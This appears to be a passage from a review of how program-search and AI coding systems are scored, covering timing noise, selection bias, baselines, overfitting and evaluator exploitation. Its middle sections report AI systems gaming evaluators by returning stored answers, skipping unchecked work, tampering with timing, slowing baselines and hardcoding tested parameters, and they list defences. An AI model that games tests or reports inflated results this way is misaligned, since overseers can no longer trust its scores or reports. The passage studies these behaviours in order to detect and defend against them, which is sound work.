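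Very short programs are hard to time because fixed overhead, such as the time taken to launch them, makes up much of the measurement. Feng and colleagues timed GPU kernels that take under 0.1 milliseconds and found that, even on a reserved GPU, about one repeat in twenty was at least 12.1% slower than the first measurement. *KernelFoundry* (2026), an evolutionary search for GPU kernels, therefore runs each candidate for at least a second to warm up, then for at least another second to measure it.

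Memory layout is harder to notice. A program's speed depends on where its code and data sit in memory, because their placement affects how well the processor's caches work. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) varied two seemingly irrelevant details that affect this placement, the order in which the build process joined the compiled files and the total size of the settings that the operating system passes to every program. Changing them often led to contradictory conclusions about whether a compiler's highest optimisation level helped. The bias appeared on every processor and compiler they tried, and none of the 133 recent papers they surveyed had dealt with it adequately.

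Curtsinger and Berger (2013) found in *STABILIZER* that changing the order in which a program's files are linked could slow it by up to 57%. More runs of the same compiled program don't help, because they sample only one arrangement of its code. Their tool reshuffles the layout repeatedly while the program runs, so lucky and unlucky layouts average out. Using it, they found that the effect of moving from the second-highest optimisation level to the highest was indistinguishable from random noise.

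In program search, every edit can also move the rest of the code in memory, so a useless edit can produce a speed-up that repeats reliably on the test machine but disappears after the next edit.

### How choosing the best inflates the score

Suppose that good practice has removed all these systematic errors and only random error is left. Let *N* candidates all have the same true running time μ, and let candidate *i* have the measured time

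T<sub>i</sub> = μ − σZ<sub>i</sub>,

where the Z<sub>i</sub> are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. The search keeps the candidate with the shortest measured time, which is the one with the largest Z<sub>i</sub>. On average, that time is

E[min T<sub>i</sub>] = μ − σκ<sub>N</sub>,  where κ<sub>N</sub> = E[max(Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>N</sub>)].

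The probability that all *N* draws are at most *z* is Φ(z)<sup>N</sup>, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and so

κ<sub>N</sub> = ∫ z · N φ(z) Φ(z)<sup>N−1</sup> dz,

where φ is the normal density. For *N* = 1,000 the integral is about 3.24. If σ is 2% of the running time, the winner appears to be 6.5% faster than it really is, although no candidate is faster than any other:

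| Equally fast candidates | κ<sub>N</sub> | Apparent gain, one run each | Apparent gain, average of 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% | 1.5% |

Averaging 25 runs per candidate divides σ by five, but 1,000 candidates then need 25,000 runs. Measuring only the winner again takes far fewer. The error in the new measurement is independent of the error that helped this candidate win, so the expected result is μ and the false gain disappears on average. If the search instead re-times several finalists and reports the best new time, some of the bias returns.

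The table's figures are for normally distributed errors. Real timing errors are often lopsided, with occasional very slow runs but few very fast ones, so the false gain can be smaller than the table shows.

A fresh measurement corrects the reported gain, but the search may still have picked the wrong program. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true speeds differ. If those speeds have standard deviation *s* and the measurement errors are independent, the winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is κ<sub>N</sub>√(s² + σ²), and only the fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of that lead is real. With 1,000 candidates, *s* = 1% and σ = 2%, the expected measured lead is 7.2%, but the expected true lead is 1.4%. Averaging 25 runs per candidate reduces the measured lead to 3.5% and raises the true lead to 3.0%, because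 the search chooses a better program.

A lucky score can also affect the rest of a search, because later candidates have to beat a score that the lucky program may never reach again. Hu and Tang looked for this effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and the scores are noisy because they come from a small set of test questions. Their results are consistent with the effect, but they did not isolate the cause. The stricter acceptance rules they tested did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored best.

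Cheng and colleagues encountered noisy scores when evolving rules that control traffic in a data-centre network. The noise came from a simulator that randomised when each data flow started, so it had nothing to do with a clock, but it affected the three search frameworks differently:

- ShinkaEvolve regularly summarises which ideas have worked and feeds the summary into later prompts. Early luck shaped these summaries, and identical runs differed by what the researchers call a "14.71 point variance".
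- GEPA first tries each proposal on a small sample and drops it if the score doesn't improve. It rejected 89–97% of proposals, including valid ones with unlucky scores. With GPT-5, all three of its runs finished exactly level with the published method, at 68.97.
- OpenEvolve was the most resilient, and its three runs with GPT-5 averaged about 92. The researchers credit its diverse population, which keeps the search from depending on any single score.

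The frameworks differ in many other ways, and three runs each are too few to prove that noise handling caused the difference in results. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median, and running more iterations before summarising what has worked. One interrupted measurement hardly changes a median, but a mean is more precise if the errors are normally distributed. Neither the median nor the mean removes the selection effect.

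### Counting work instead of timing it

A *cost model* avoids timing noise by calculating a program's score instead of timing it. It can count arithmetic operations, processor instructions or bytes moved, or simulate the machine. With fixed settings, the same program always gets the same score, so even a tiny improvement is visible without repeated runs.

A count of operations is a proxy for running time, and each kind of count leaves something out. Suppose two programs add up a large table, one row by row and the other column by column. They perform the same number of additions, but if the computer stores the table row by row, the second program can be several times slower because it keeps jumping to distant parts of memory.

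Counting the bytes moved predicts running time well when moving data is the bottleneck. Agarwal and colleagues used this count to predict the time for one training update of a language model's 14.7 billion parameters. The update moves about 88 gigabytes, which should take 59 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, and the measured time was 56 milliseconds. The count would help little in predicting the time for large matrix multiplications, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

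Memory use can also be a poor guide to speed. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written GPU kernels with PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. On problems with a single operation, GPT-5.5's code used less memory than PyTorch 82% of the time but was faster only 52% of the time.

Simulators can include more of the machine's behaviour, but they take longer to run. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Create Faster, Validated, Multi-Core Simulations* (Weaver, 2010) describes researchers sacrificing accuracy to get results in a reasonable time. According to Cheng and colleagues, the detail a simulator needs depends partly on which solutions the search will explore. A simulator accurate enough for the methods people had already tried may therefore be inaccurate for a new one.

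A repeatable score can still be biased. Mytkowicz and colleagues found layout bias even on a simulated processor. Cost models and predictors that learn from past timings are therefore most useful for narrowing down the candidates before someone times the best ones on real hardware.

### Gains that shrink on other chips and in full applications

Even a perfect measurement applies only to the machine and workload that produced it. *KernelBenchX* (2026) measured AI-written GPU kernels on six types of GPU, comparing each kernel with PyTorch on the same GPU. The typical kernel's speed-up was 2.15 times as large on its best GPU as on its worst, and in the most extreme case it was 21.4 times as large. Among the correct kernels, 18% were slower than PyTorch on NVIDIA's A100, compared with 76% on its L20.

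Writing new code for each chip doesn't necessarily solve this. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code wrote GPU kernels for 110 operations on six hardware platforms, using a language that works on all of them. On each platform, at least 83% of the kernels were correct. They averaged 0.86 times the speed of the reference code on NVIDIA hardware, but only 0.18 times on one of the other platforms.

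Running time also depends on the input. *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) reports that changing only the shape of a simulation's input altered its running time by a factor of 1.35 on one GPU and 1.19 on another.

Gains also shrink inside a full application, because most of the application's time goes on other work. If an operation takes a share *p* of the running time and becomes *k* times as fast, the total time falls by

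p(1 − 1/k).

Agarwal and colleagues verified a median speed-up of 1.235 on KernelBench. Speeding up an operation by that much cuts total running time by 7.6% if the operation takes 40% of the time, but by only 0.6% if it takes 3%. When they profiled a language model with 70 billion parameters, only 8.9% of its running time went on operations that generated GPU kernels were likely to improve. Most of the rest went on code that specialists had already optimised heavily. Agarwal and colleagues project a total saving of about 1.3% for this model and 8.6% for a recommendation system in which the improvable operations took 58.2% of the running time.

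In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from real code changes in PyTorch and two systems for running language models, then tested AI-written GPU kernels inside the original software. The average speed-up of the whole system was about 1×, or essentially no gain. *KForge* (2026) notes that such systems choose, tune and merge operations together. A GPU kernel that is faster in isolation may therefore prevent a merger that would have saved more time.

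Timing the full application measures the right thing, but small gains are hard to detect. With measurement noise of 2%, a saving of 0.6% takes about 90 runs of each version to stand out by two standard errors. Timing one operation alone gives a much clearer signal, but a search guided by it can use its compute on gains that users never notice.

### What a fairer baseline did to claimed speed-ups

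A speed-up is a ratio, so it also depends on the program used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues retested seven leading models from May 2026 on KernelBench's 250 problems, with two changes to the evaluator.

The first change was to use a faster baseline. KernelBench's standard 32-bit baseline multiplies matrices without Tensor Cores, the special units for that operation on recent NVIDIA GPUs. One line of code switches them on, with a small loss of precision. PyTorch then runs more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

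The second change was a set of hidden tests that made the original inputs larger, smaller or negative. KernelBench's random inputs are never negative, so a program for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, can pass by returning its input unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that did this whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The original evaluator accepted it and recorded a speed-up of 374×.

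Together, the hidden tests and the new baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its GPU kernels went from faster than PyTorch to slower. The other six models scored lower than GPT-5.5. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90×. On chains of operations, which often include matrix multiplication, the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85×.

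The inflated speed-ups were repeatable, so more careful timing would not have exposed either problem. A slow baseline doesn't change how a search ranks its candidates, since it affects all their scores equally. But it makes switching on Tensor Cores look like a discovery, so people may stop the search too early.

Despite the lower average, GPT-5.5 still wrote GPU kernels that beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. With a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, it averaged a 1.63× speedup on chains of operations. Each model also had only five independent attempts per problem and no feedback, whereas a program search can revise its code after every measurement. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the models with PyTorch's ordinary mode. PyTorch's built-in compiler, which merges operations automatically, would have been harder to beat on the more complex problems.

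## How do search systems exploit flaws in their evaluators?

GPT-5.5's program for ReLU scored 374× through a loophole that the benchmark's designers had left by accident. This is called *evaluator exploitation*, or reward hacking. Unlike a lucky timing, an exploit can score just as highly every time the measurement is repeated.

### Why a search finds flaws without looking for them

A language model keeps a cache of data about its prompt, and discarding part of the cache saves memory. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which entries to keep. The evaluator scored each rule by how well the model answered questions with the smaller cache. In one run, an edit removed the few characters of code that cut the list of entries to the allowed length. The new rule kept the whole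 cache, so the model lost no accuracy and the rule got an artificially high score.

A reader could take that edit for an ordinary bug. It scored well because the evaluator checked the answers but didn't properly check the length of the list. A search that ranks candidates by score alone can't distinguish a bug that raises the score from a good idea.

Longer searches find rarer flaws. Suppose that one edit in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. A search that tries 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding such an edit, one that tries 10,000 has a 63% chance, and one that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one. Exploits also gain an advantage as the search goes on, because a correct program can only run so fast, while one that interferes with the clock can report any time. Once real improvements become rare, an exploit may be the easiest way left to raise the score.

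*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study, measured how often agents raised their test scores without any real gain. The agents optimised code against public tests, and the researchers scored the same code on tasks the agents couldn't access. The share of optimisations that improved only the public score rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Exploits also spread from one candidate to the next. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), an NVIDIA study, had agents make 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench problems. Once one attempt contained an exploit, later attempts tended to inherit it. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models, found exploits that the other two rarely did. In each set-up, an automatic reviewer flagged between 104 and 139 of GPT-5.2's attempts for returning a fixed or stored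 answer. The researchers think the weaker models lacked the sophisticated reasoning needed to get such an answer past the correctness test.

### Four kinds of exploit

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark of 235 GPU kernel problems taken from 124 AI models, and had agents write fast solutions. Run-time checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 of about 4,060 submissions, or 14.5%. Most of the rejected submissions belong to the last three of these kinds:

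| Kind | How the score rises | Share of SOL-ExecBench submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | the candidate skips work, or breaks a rule, that no test covers | no figure |
| Stored answers | it returns an earlier result instead of computing a new one | 1.6% |
| Altered measurement | it changes the reported time, or does the work where the clock doesn't count it | 3.3% and 2.5% |
| Reduced precision | it calculates with fewer digits than the task requires | 6.4% |

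The first row has no figure because Lin and colleagues dropped problems with exploitable specifications before releasing the benchmark. Reduced precision is the most debatable kind, since lower precision is often a legitimate way to save time. Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the results stay within a tight tolerance. Without reduced precision, the total falls to 8.1%.

Missing constraints let all three models in the NVIDIA study skip required steps, such as capping extreme values. Some programs computed only part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. A check for skipped work can be easy to write, as Cheng and colleagues point out for schedulers, but someone has to think of it before the search exploits its absence. Missing constraints also include the gaps between sample points that AlphaEvolve exploited in mathematics and the loose tolerances that let blank outputs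 pass.

A search system can also inflate a measured speed-up by slowing the baseline, without tampering with the clock. In Zhong, Segal and colleagues' *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), an agent told to cheat did this on a KernelBench problem and recorded a speed-up of 93,862×. That agent could read the evaluator's code, and agents without that access did not find the trick in 49 attempts.

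Whether a shortcut counts as an exploit can depend on what the evaluator is for. One KernelBench problem multiplies matrices, keeps only the largest entry in each row, and then subtracts the row's mean. Each row holds a single number by then, so subtracting the mean always gives zero, and the last step leaves zero unchanged. A program that skips the calculation and writes zeros is correct for every input, and very fast. That would be a discovery for someone who needed this calculation, but it doesn't measure a model's skill at writing GPU kernels. The NVIDIA researchers left the problem out of their study.

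### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case began in February 2025, when the company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary search for GPU kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the search matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52×, and a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

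*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana threw out some early results because programs had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user later examined the published code and found that some programs avoided the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory.

By 24 February, four days after the date on the report, Sakana had confirmed the exploit and apologised. It said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and it promised to revise the paper. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, describes a similar trick in which a program that does nothing still passes because of the way the evaluator reuses memory.

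*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) presented the revised work. A newer version of the system averaged a 3.13× speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49× when the researchers excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some programs that exploited loopholes had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120×. The new figures don't directly correct the original ones, because the models, the number of tasks and the type of average all changed.

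The NVIDIA researchers later reviewed the original archive. For each of their 59 problems, they started with the fastest program that had passed Sakana's tests and tried slower ones until a language-model reviewer accepted one. They went through 450 programs to find acceptable ones for 52 problems. Some of the rejected programs were correct but only called existing library code. By Sakana's timings, the accepted programs had an average speed-up of 1.13×.

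Sorting an archive by speed puts successful exploits at the top, so the fastest results are also the most suspect. Publishing the code let outsiders find the flaw within days.

### How often does it happen?

Measured rates of evaluator exploitation range from about 3% to more than 70%, mainly because the studies count different things. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied public competitions to write GPU kernels for AMD chips.

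| Source | What counts as a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | a submission that the checks or the reviewer rejected | 14.5% of about 4,060 |
| Baslak and colleagues | a hacked competition entry, before new defences | 3.45% of 141,800 |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | an optimisation that improved the public score with no real gain | 73.8% on KernelBench, 46.8% on ALE-Bench |
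| Zhong and colleagues | a task that a model could pass without solving it | 16% of 1,968 |

The highest figures come from the broadest definition, which counts any optimisation that improves only the public score. Such an optimisation may exploit a flaw, or it may suit the public tests by chance, which is ordinary overfitting. Zhong and colleagues counted tasks instead of attempts, and they told the models to look for shortcuts. Their 16% therefore measures the share of evaluators with a flaw that current models can find, and is weak evidence of how often a model would use one unprompted.

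Cheating rates varied widely between models in Gray Swan's comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, so a model's ability to find exploits does not determine how often it uses them.

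A low rate of exploits offers little protection when a search tries thousands of candidates, because selection may well move those few to the top.

### What each defence misses

One defence, recommended by Cheng and colleagues, is to let the search edit only a small part of the program, so that it can't change the clock, the tests or the expected answers. Lin and colleagues also run each submission in a separate process and check that it hasn't replaced the timing functions. These measures make it harder to tamper with the measurement, but they don't help when the evaluator fails to check a constraint. Poudel and colleagues let their search edit only two functions, and it still found an exploit in the list that one of them returned. Their evaluator now checks the list and, if a rule keeps too many entries, rejects it as invalid without scoring its quality.

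Evaluators can also check for physically impossible speeds. A GPU can perform only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second, so each problem has a shortest possible running time. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the evaluator flagged any program that beat this limit by more than 10%. It seldom flagged any, because most exploits didn't produce impossible speeds. For the 59 problems, the limit was on average 7.46 times as fast as PyTorch, so a fake speed-up of 3× would often go unnoticed. The check can also flag correct code. The limit is calculated from the size of the inputs, not their values, so it includes the time for a matrix multiplication even when the answer is always zero, which a correct program could skip. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a result beyond the limit as a reason to inspect both the program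 and the estimate.

Hidden tests catch programs that work only on the visible inputs, as they did with GPT-5.5's ReLU program. They are much less useful against a program that returns the right answer but a false running time. They also become less useful with repeated use, because each time people revise the search in response to hidden test results, some information about the tests leaks into the search.

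A language model that reads the code can catch exploits that nobody wrote a specific test for. In the NVIDIA study, the reviewing model received the candidate and reference programs and a description of the work the problem requires. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's average speed-up was 2.85× with the full set of checks and would have been 5.34× without them. Exploits accounted for most of the difference.

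But language-model reviewers make mistakes. Lange and colleagues built three to spot faulty GPU kernels, and they were right 73–82% of the time on sets of 30 programs. Those programs contained ordinary errors, so the figures don't measure how well the reviewers detect cheating. Suppose, though, that a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each exploit. If a search produces eight exploits, the chance of catching them all is 17%, and a single missed exploit can become the search's top-scoring program. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a detector that takes a majority vote among several GPT-5 reviews. Voting reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help with an exploit that the model consistently misjudges. A candidate program might also mislead the reviewer, which is a problem for any evaluator that relies on a language model's judgement.

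Baslak and colleagues combine several of these defences in KernelGuard, which uses fixed rules, a cautious version of the physical limit, and a language-model judge. When the judge identifies a new exploit with high confidence, its finding becomes another fixed rule, which takes little compute to run. The share of hacked entries fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after the competitions adopted the system, though other changes may have contributed and the figures include only recognised hacks. New exploits still appear, so Lin and colleagues have a person review every program before it becomes a new baseline for their benchmark.

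Asking agents not to cheat is easier but unreliable. When the NVIDIA researchers told GPT-5-mini not to cheat, the number of attempts with exploits fell from 35 to 19 in one set-up but rose from 50 to 95 in another. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a step in which the agent criticises its own work. This lowered the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made the hacking worse in some settings.

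### Can AI agents repair the evaluator?

These defences mostly depend on people anticipating an exploit or recognising one afterwards. Zhong and colleagues automated this work with a loop of three roles. An attacker tries to pass the evaluator without solving the task, a fixer patches the evaluator to block the exploit, and a solver tries the task honestly. The patch takes effect only if the honest solution still passes. Fixes to shared code also spread to other tasks, so the final evaluator for one KernelBench problem contained patches from 13 other problems.

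The loop needs many rounds because one task can have several unrelated flaws. In a task that asked for a virtual display with three screen sizes, agents found three separate ways to fake the display, so blocking any one of them would have left the other two open.

On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash played both the attacker and the fixer for about a day. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired evaluator with programs by two stronger models, some written to cheat and others written honestly:

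| Evaluator | Attacks that succeed: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attacks that succeed: Claude Opus 4.7 | Honest programs that pass: Gemini | Honest programs that pass: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| Repaired by the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repaired, then relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The middle row shows that the loop had made the evaluator useless, since it rejected every honest program as well. The researchers had used a fixed reference program as the solver to save time. That program never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code, so it still passed when the patches blocked that method. The researchers later gave the fixer some honest programs that had failed, and it relaxed the rules responsible. During the run, the fixer had detected the fault and corrected most of it unprompted, but an update from the shared patches overwrote the correction.

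Progress was also uneven. With the same relaxation applied to earlier versions, the success rate of Gemini's attacks was 2% after the second round, 61% after the fifth and 0% from the eighth onwards. Stopping the loop after the fifth round could have left the evaluator almost as weak as at the start.

The final 0% is a narrower result than it seems. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12×, so a fake 3× would have counted as a failed attack. The researchers generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the evaluator, so no attacker in this test could adapt to the repairs. With 49 attacks per model and no successes, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be about 6%. The loop's own attacker, which could read the evaluator's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

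The loop did less well on Terminal Bench, a varied collection of command-line tasks. Here an AI agent acted as the solver and caught many of the patches that were too strict. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave Gemini hints about exploits that people had devised, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%, because some patches assumed one way of solving the task. For example, in a task about debugging a statistical model, a new test compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference and rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method.

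Patching the evaluator cannot fix every flaw. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the evaluator can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file first. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different test environment.

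## Do discovered heuristics work on instances they were not scored on?

A program can pass every check without exploiting a flaw in the evaluator and still do badly on inputs it was not scored on. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the search. If the goal is to solve a single open problem, such as constructing a large cap set in dimension 8, the program only needs to work on that instance.

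A heuristic, meaning a quick rule for a problem that is too hard to solve optimally, is usually meant for reuse. The evaluator scores a heuristic *h* on a sample of instances x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>N</sub>, and the search maximises

(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> score(h, x<sub>i</sub>).

Users care about a heuristic's average performance over all the instances they will ever meet. *Overfitting* means doing well on the instances used for scoring and worse on others of interest. Repeating the evaluation can't reveal overfitting, because the same instances give the same score. Detecting it requires *held-out instances*, which the search never sees. AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode can also overfit.

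### Packing items one at a time

In online bin packing, items arrive one by one, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. In one version that Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave to FunSearch, item sizes are random whole numbers from 20 to 100 and each bin holds 150. The standard rule, *best-fit*, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it and opens a new bin if none does.

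FunSearch evolved its rule on 20 sequences of 120 items. The result is a list of if-statements that score each bin by the gap the new item would leave. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out that several of the statements never affect the outcome. In effect, the rule does this:

1. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, use the bin with roughly the smallest gap.
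2. Otherwise, use the first bin that would still have at least 22 left. An empty bin always qualifies.

The rule therefore never leaves a gap between 8 and 21. The smallest item is 20, so any gap under 20 left in a bin is wasted. A gap of 20 or 21 is nearly as bad because almost no items fit it.

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units of space left and another has 100. Best-fit puts the item in the first bin, which closes that bin with 15 units wasted, a tenth of its capacity. The FunSearch rule puts the item in the second bin and keeps the first open. An item of size 68 to 75 would almost fill the first bin, and about one item in ten is in that range.

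Waiting for a suitable item helps only if one arrives before the sequence ends. On 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, Herrmann and Pallez found that the FunSearch rule beat best-fit by 2.0% on average. On sequences shorter than about 90 items, it did worse than best-fit, presumably because too many bins still had unfilled space at the end.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, report results for the same rule on four standard sets of sequences with this range of sizes. The percentages show how far each rule exceeded a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin:

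| Items in the sequence | Best-fit | FunSearch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |

The search scored rules only on sequences of 120 items, where this rule saves about a quarter of a bin on average. The rule also works on longer sequences, saving about ten bins with 1,000 items.

The FunSearch rule depends on the smallest item being about 20. If every item had size 1, the rule would stop filling each bin at 128, because one more item would leave a gap of 21. It would then need about 17% more bins than best-fit, which would fill every bin completely.

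### Ten heuristics on 6,064 instances

Sim and colleagues tested how well such rules work on other kinds of instance. They compared five classical rules with five evolved ones, three from FunSearch and two from a similar system called Evolution of Heuristics. They used 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million.

Best-fit came first overall and won on all but two of the datasets. The FunSearch rule described above came second. It probably did well because its thresholds rarely matter when bins are large. If a bin holds 10,000, few items leave a gap of 21 or less, so the rule nearly always picks the first bin with room. First-fit, another classical rule that performs reasonably well, always does this.

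A different FunSearch rule came last on all 12 datasets. FunSearch had evolved it for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes from a particular, roughly bell-shaped Weibull distribution. On 10,000 items from that distribution, it exceeded the lower bound by only 0.37%, compared with 4.00% for best-fit. Across the 12 datasets, its excess was almost 20 times that of best-fit, and it came last even on one that used a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

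Testing on held-out sequences from the original distribution would not have revealed this weakness, because the rule does extremely well on them. Such a test can show that a heuristic has overfitted to particular instances, but not that it depends on the distribution those instances came from.

Sim and colleagues also generated 900 new sequences with item sizes from 20 to 100, the same range the first FunSearch rule came from. They ordered the items in each sequence so that one chosen heuristic beat all the others. On the 800 sequences designed for other heuristics to win, the FunSearch rule came within 2% of the winner 77% of the time, compared with 53% for best-fit.

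The evolved rules perform well on the distributions they came from, but they aren't necessarily the best rules for those distributions. Herrmann and Pallez replaced the two thresholds with adjustable numbers, *a* for the largest gap that counts as a tight fit and *b* for the smallest gap worth leaving open. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's and 2.71% fewer than best-fit. Testing values takes a few minutes on a laptop, and people can refit the two numbers to other distributions that have few small items. The refitted versions beat every evolved heuristic in the comparison, even on the distributions those heuristics came from.

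Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on these distributions, so FunSearch had beaten a general-purpose rule on a special case that nobody seems to have worked on. They don't consider that enough to call a mathematical discovery. They also admit that knowing a better rule existed helped them find theirs.

### When a specialist is what people want

A heuristic's poor results on unfamiliar distributions don't matter if it is never used on them. A company that packs a similar mix of parcels every day can reasonably prefer a rule that suits that mix. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate that one FunSearch experiment costs $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing, which a large operation could quickly recover with a 2% saving. Herrmann and Pallez agree that automatically generated heuristics can be useful in specific applications, though a simple template with two numbers, like their own rule,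 may be cheaper.

Some developers specialise their code on purpose. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* describes a system that writes GPU kernels for the exact input shapes each AI model uses. The company argues that models of very different sizes have no reason to share a kernel if writing one takes almost no human labour.

A specialised program works as long as someone knows which inputs will occur and notices when they change. It becomes a problem when people asked the search for a general one.

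### GPU kernels that suit only the measured cases

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models optimise GPU kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. The search kept one program at a time and replaced it when a new one scored higher on a few configurations, such as particular grid sizes. According to the task descriptions, the code had to work for any configuration. After each search, Gallego ran the final program on a configuration that had not been used for scoring.

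Of 53 programs that beat the starting code by at least 5% during the search, 16 failed to carry the gain over:

| What went wrong on the held-out configuration | Programs |
|---|---|
| The optimisation favoured the measured configurations | 9 |
| The program gave wrong answers | 2 |
| The general approach suited only the measured data | 3 |
| The hardware was already near its limit, so there was nothing to gain | 2 |

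The last two are harmless, which leaves 14 real failures. All the tests ran on one Apple chip, with a single search for each combination of task and model, so the true failure rate could easily be 20% or 40%.

In one of the nine cases, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for when a parameter *d* equals 2, its value in every measured configuration. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting code in the search but 0.90 times as fast with *d* = 3. The instructions had forbidden fixing such values in advance, and the program technically complied by reading *d* at run time and branching on it.

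A search for suspicious if-statements would catch that program but miss another of the nine, in which the same model rewrote a shared multiplication routine. The rewrite made the measured mode 2.10 times as fast. The held-out mode used the routine 15 times per thread instead of 3, so it ran out of fast storage and slowed to 0.34 times its original speed.

Three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Four winning programs contained special code for it and passed, so the count of 16 understates the problem. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the searches, the special code prompted by it disappeared. In one case, the speed-up on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31× to 0.68×.

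How many instances would a trustworthy score need? Gallego derives a bound from the amount of feedback the search receives. Suppose that scores lie within a range of width *B* and that the search receives *k* bits of information about them in total. Different feedback can lead it to at most about 2<sup>k+1</sup> different programs. For any one program fixed in advance, the probability that its average over *N* random instances overstates its true average by more than *r* is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this by the number of programs and setting the result equal to an acceptable risk β gives

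r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

If the search runs for ten rounds and each returns only whether the new program beat the old one, then *k* = 10, and keeping *r* below a tenth of the range with 95% confidence requires about 530 configurations. If every round instead returns full numerical results for three configurations, as it did here, the requirement rises to about 67,000, and the bound guarantees nothing with only three.

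The bound covers the worst possible search, and most of the winning programs did work on instances they were not scored on. The bound also assumes that the instances are drawn at random from the population users care about, and the three chosen grid sizes were not.

### Visible and hidden tests for whole programs

Larger programs can overfit in a less obvious way, by handling each tested feature but not combinations of features. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a small file parser to building the core of an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them in ways the written specification required.

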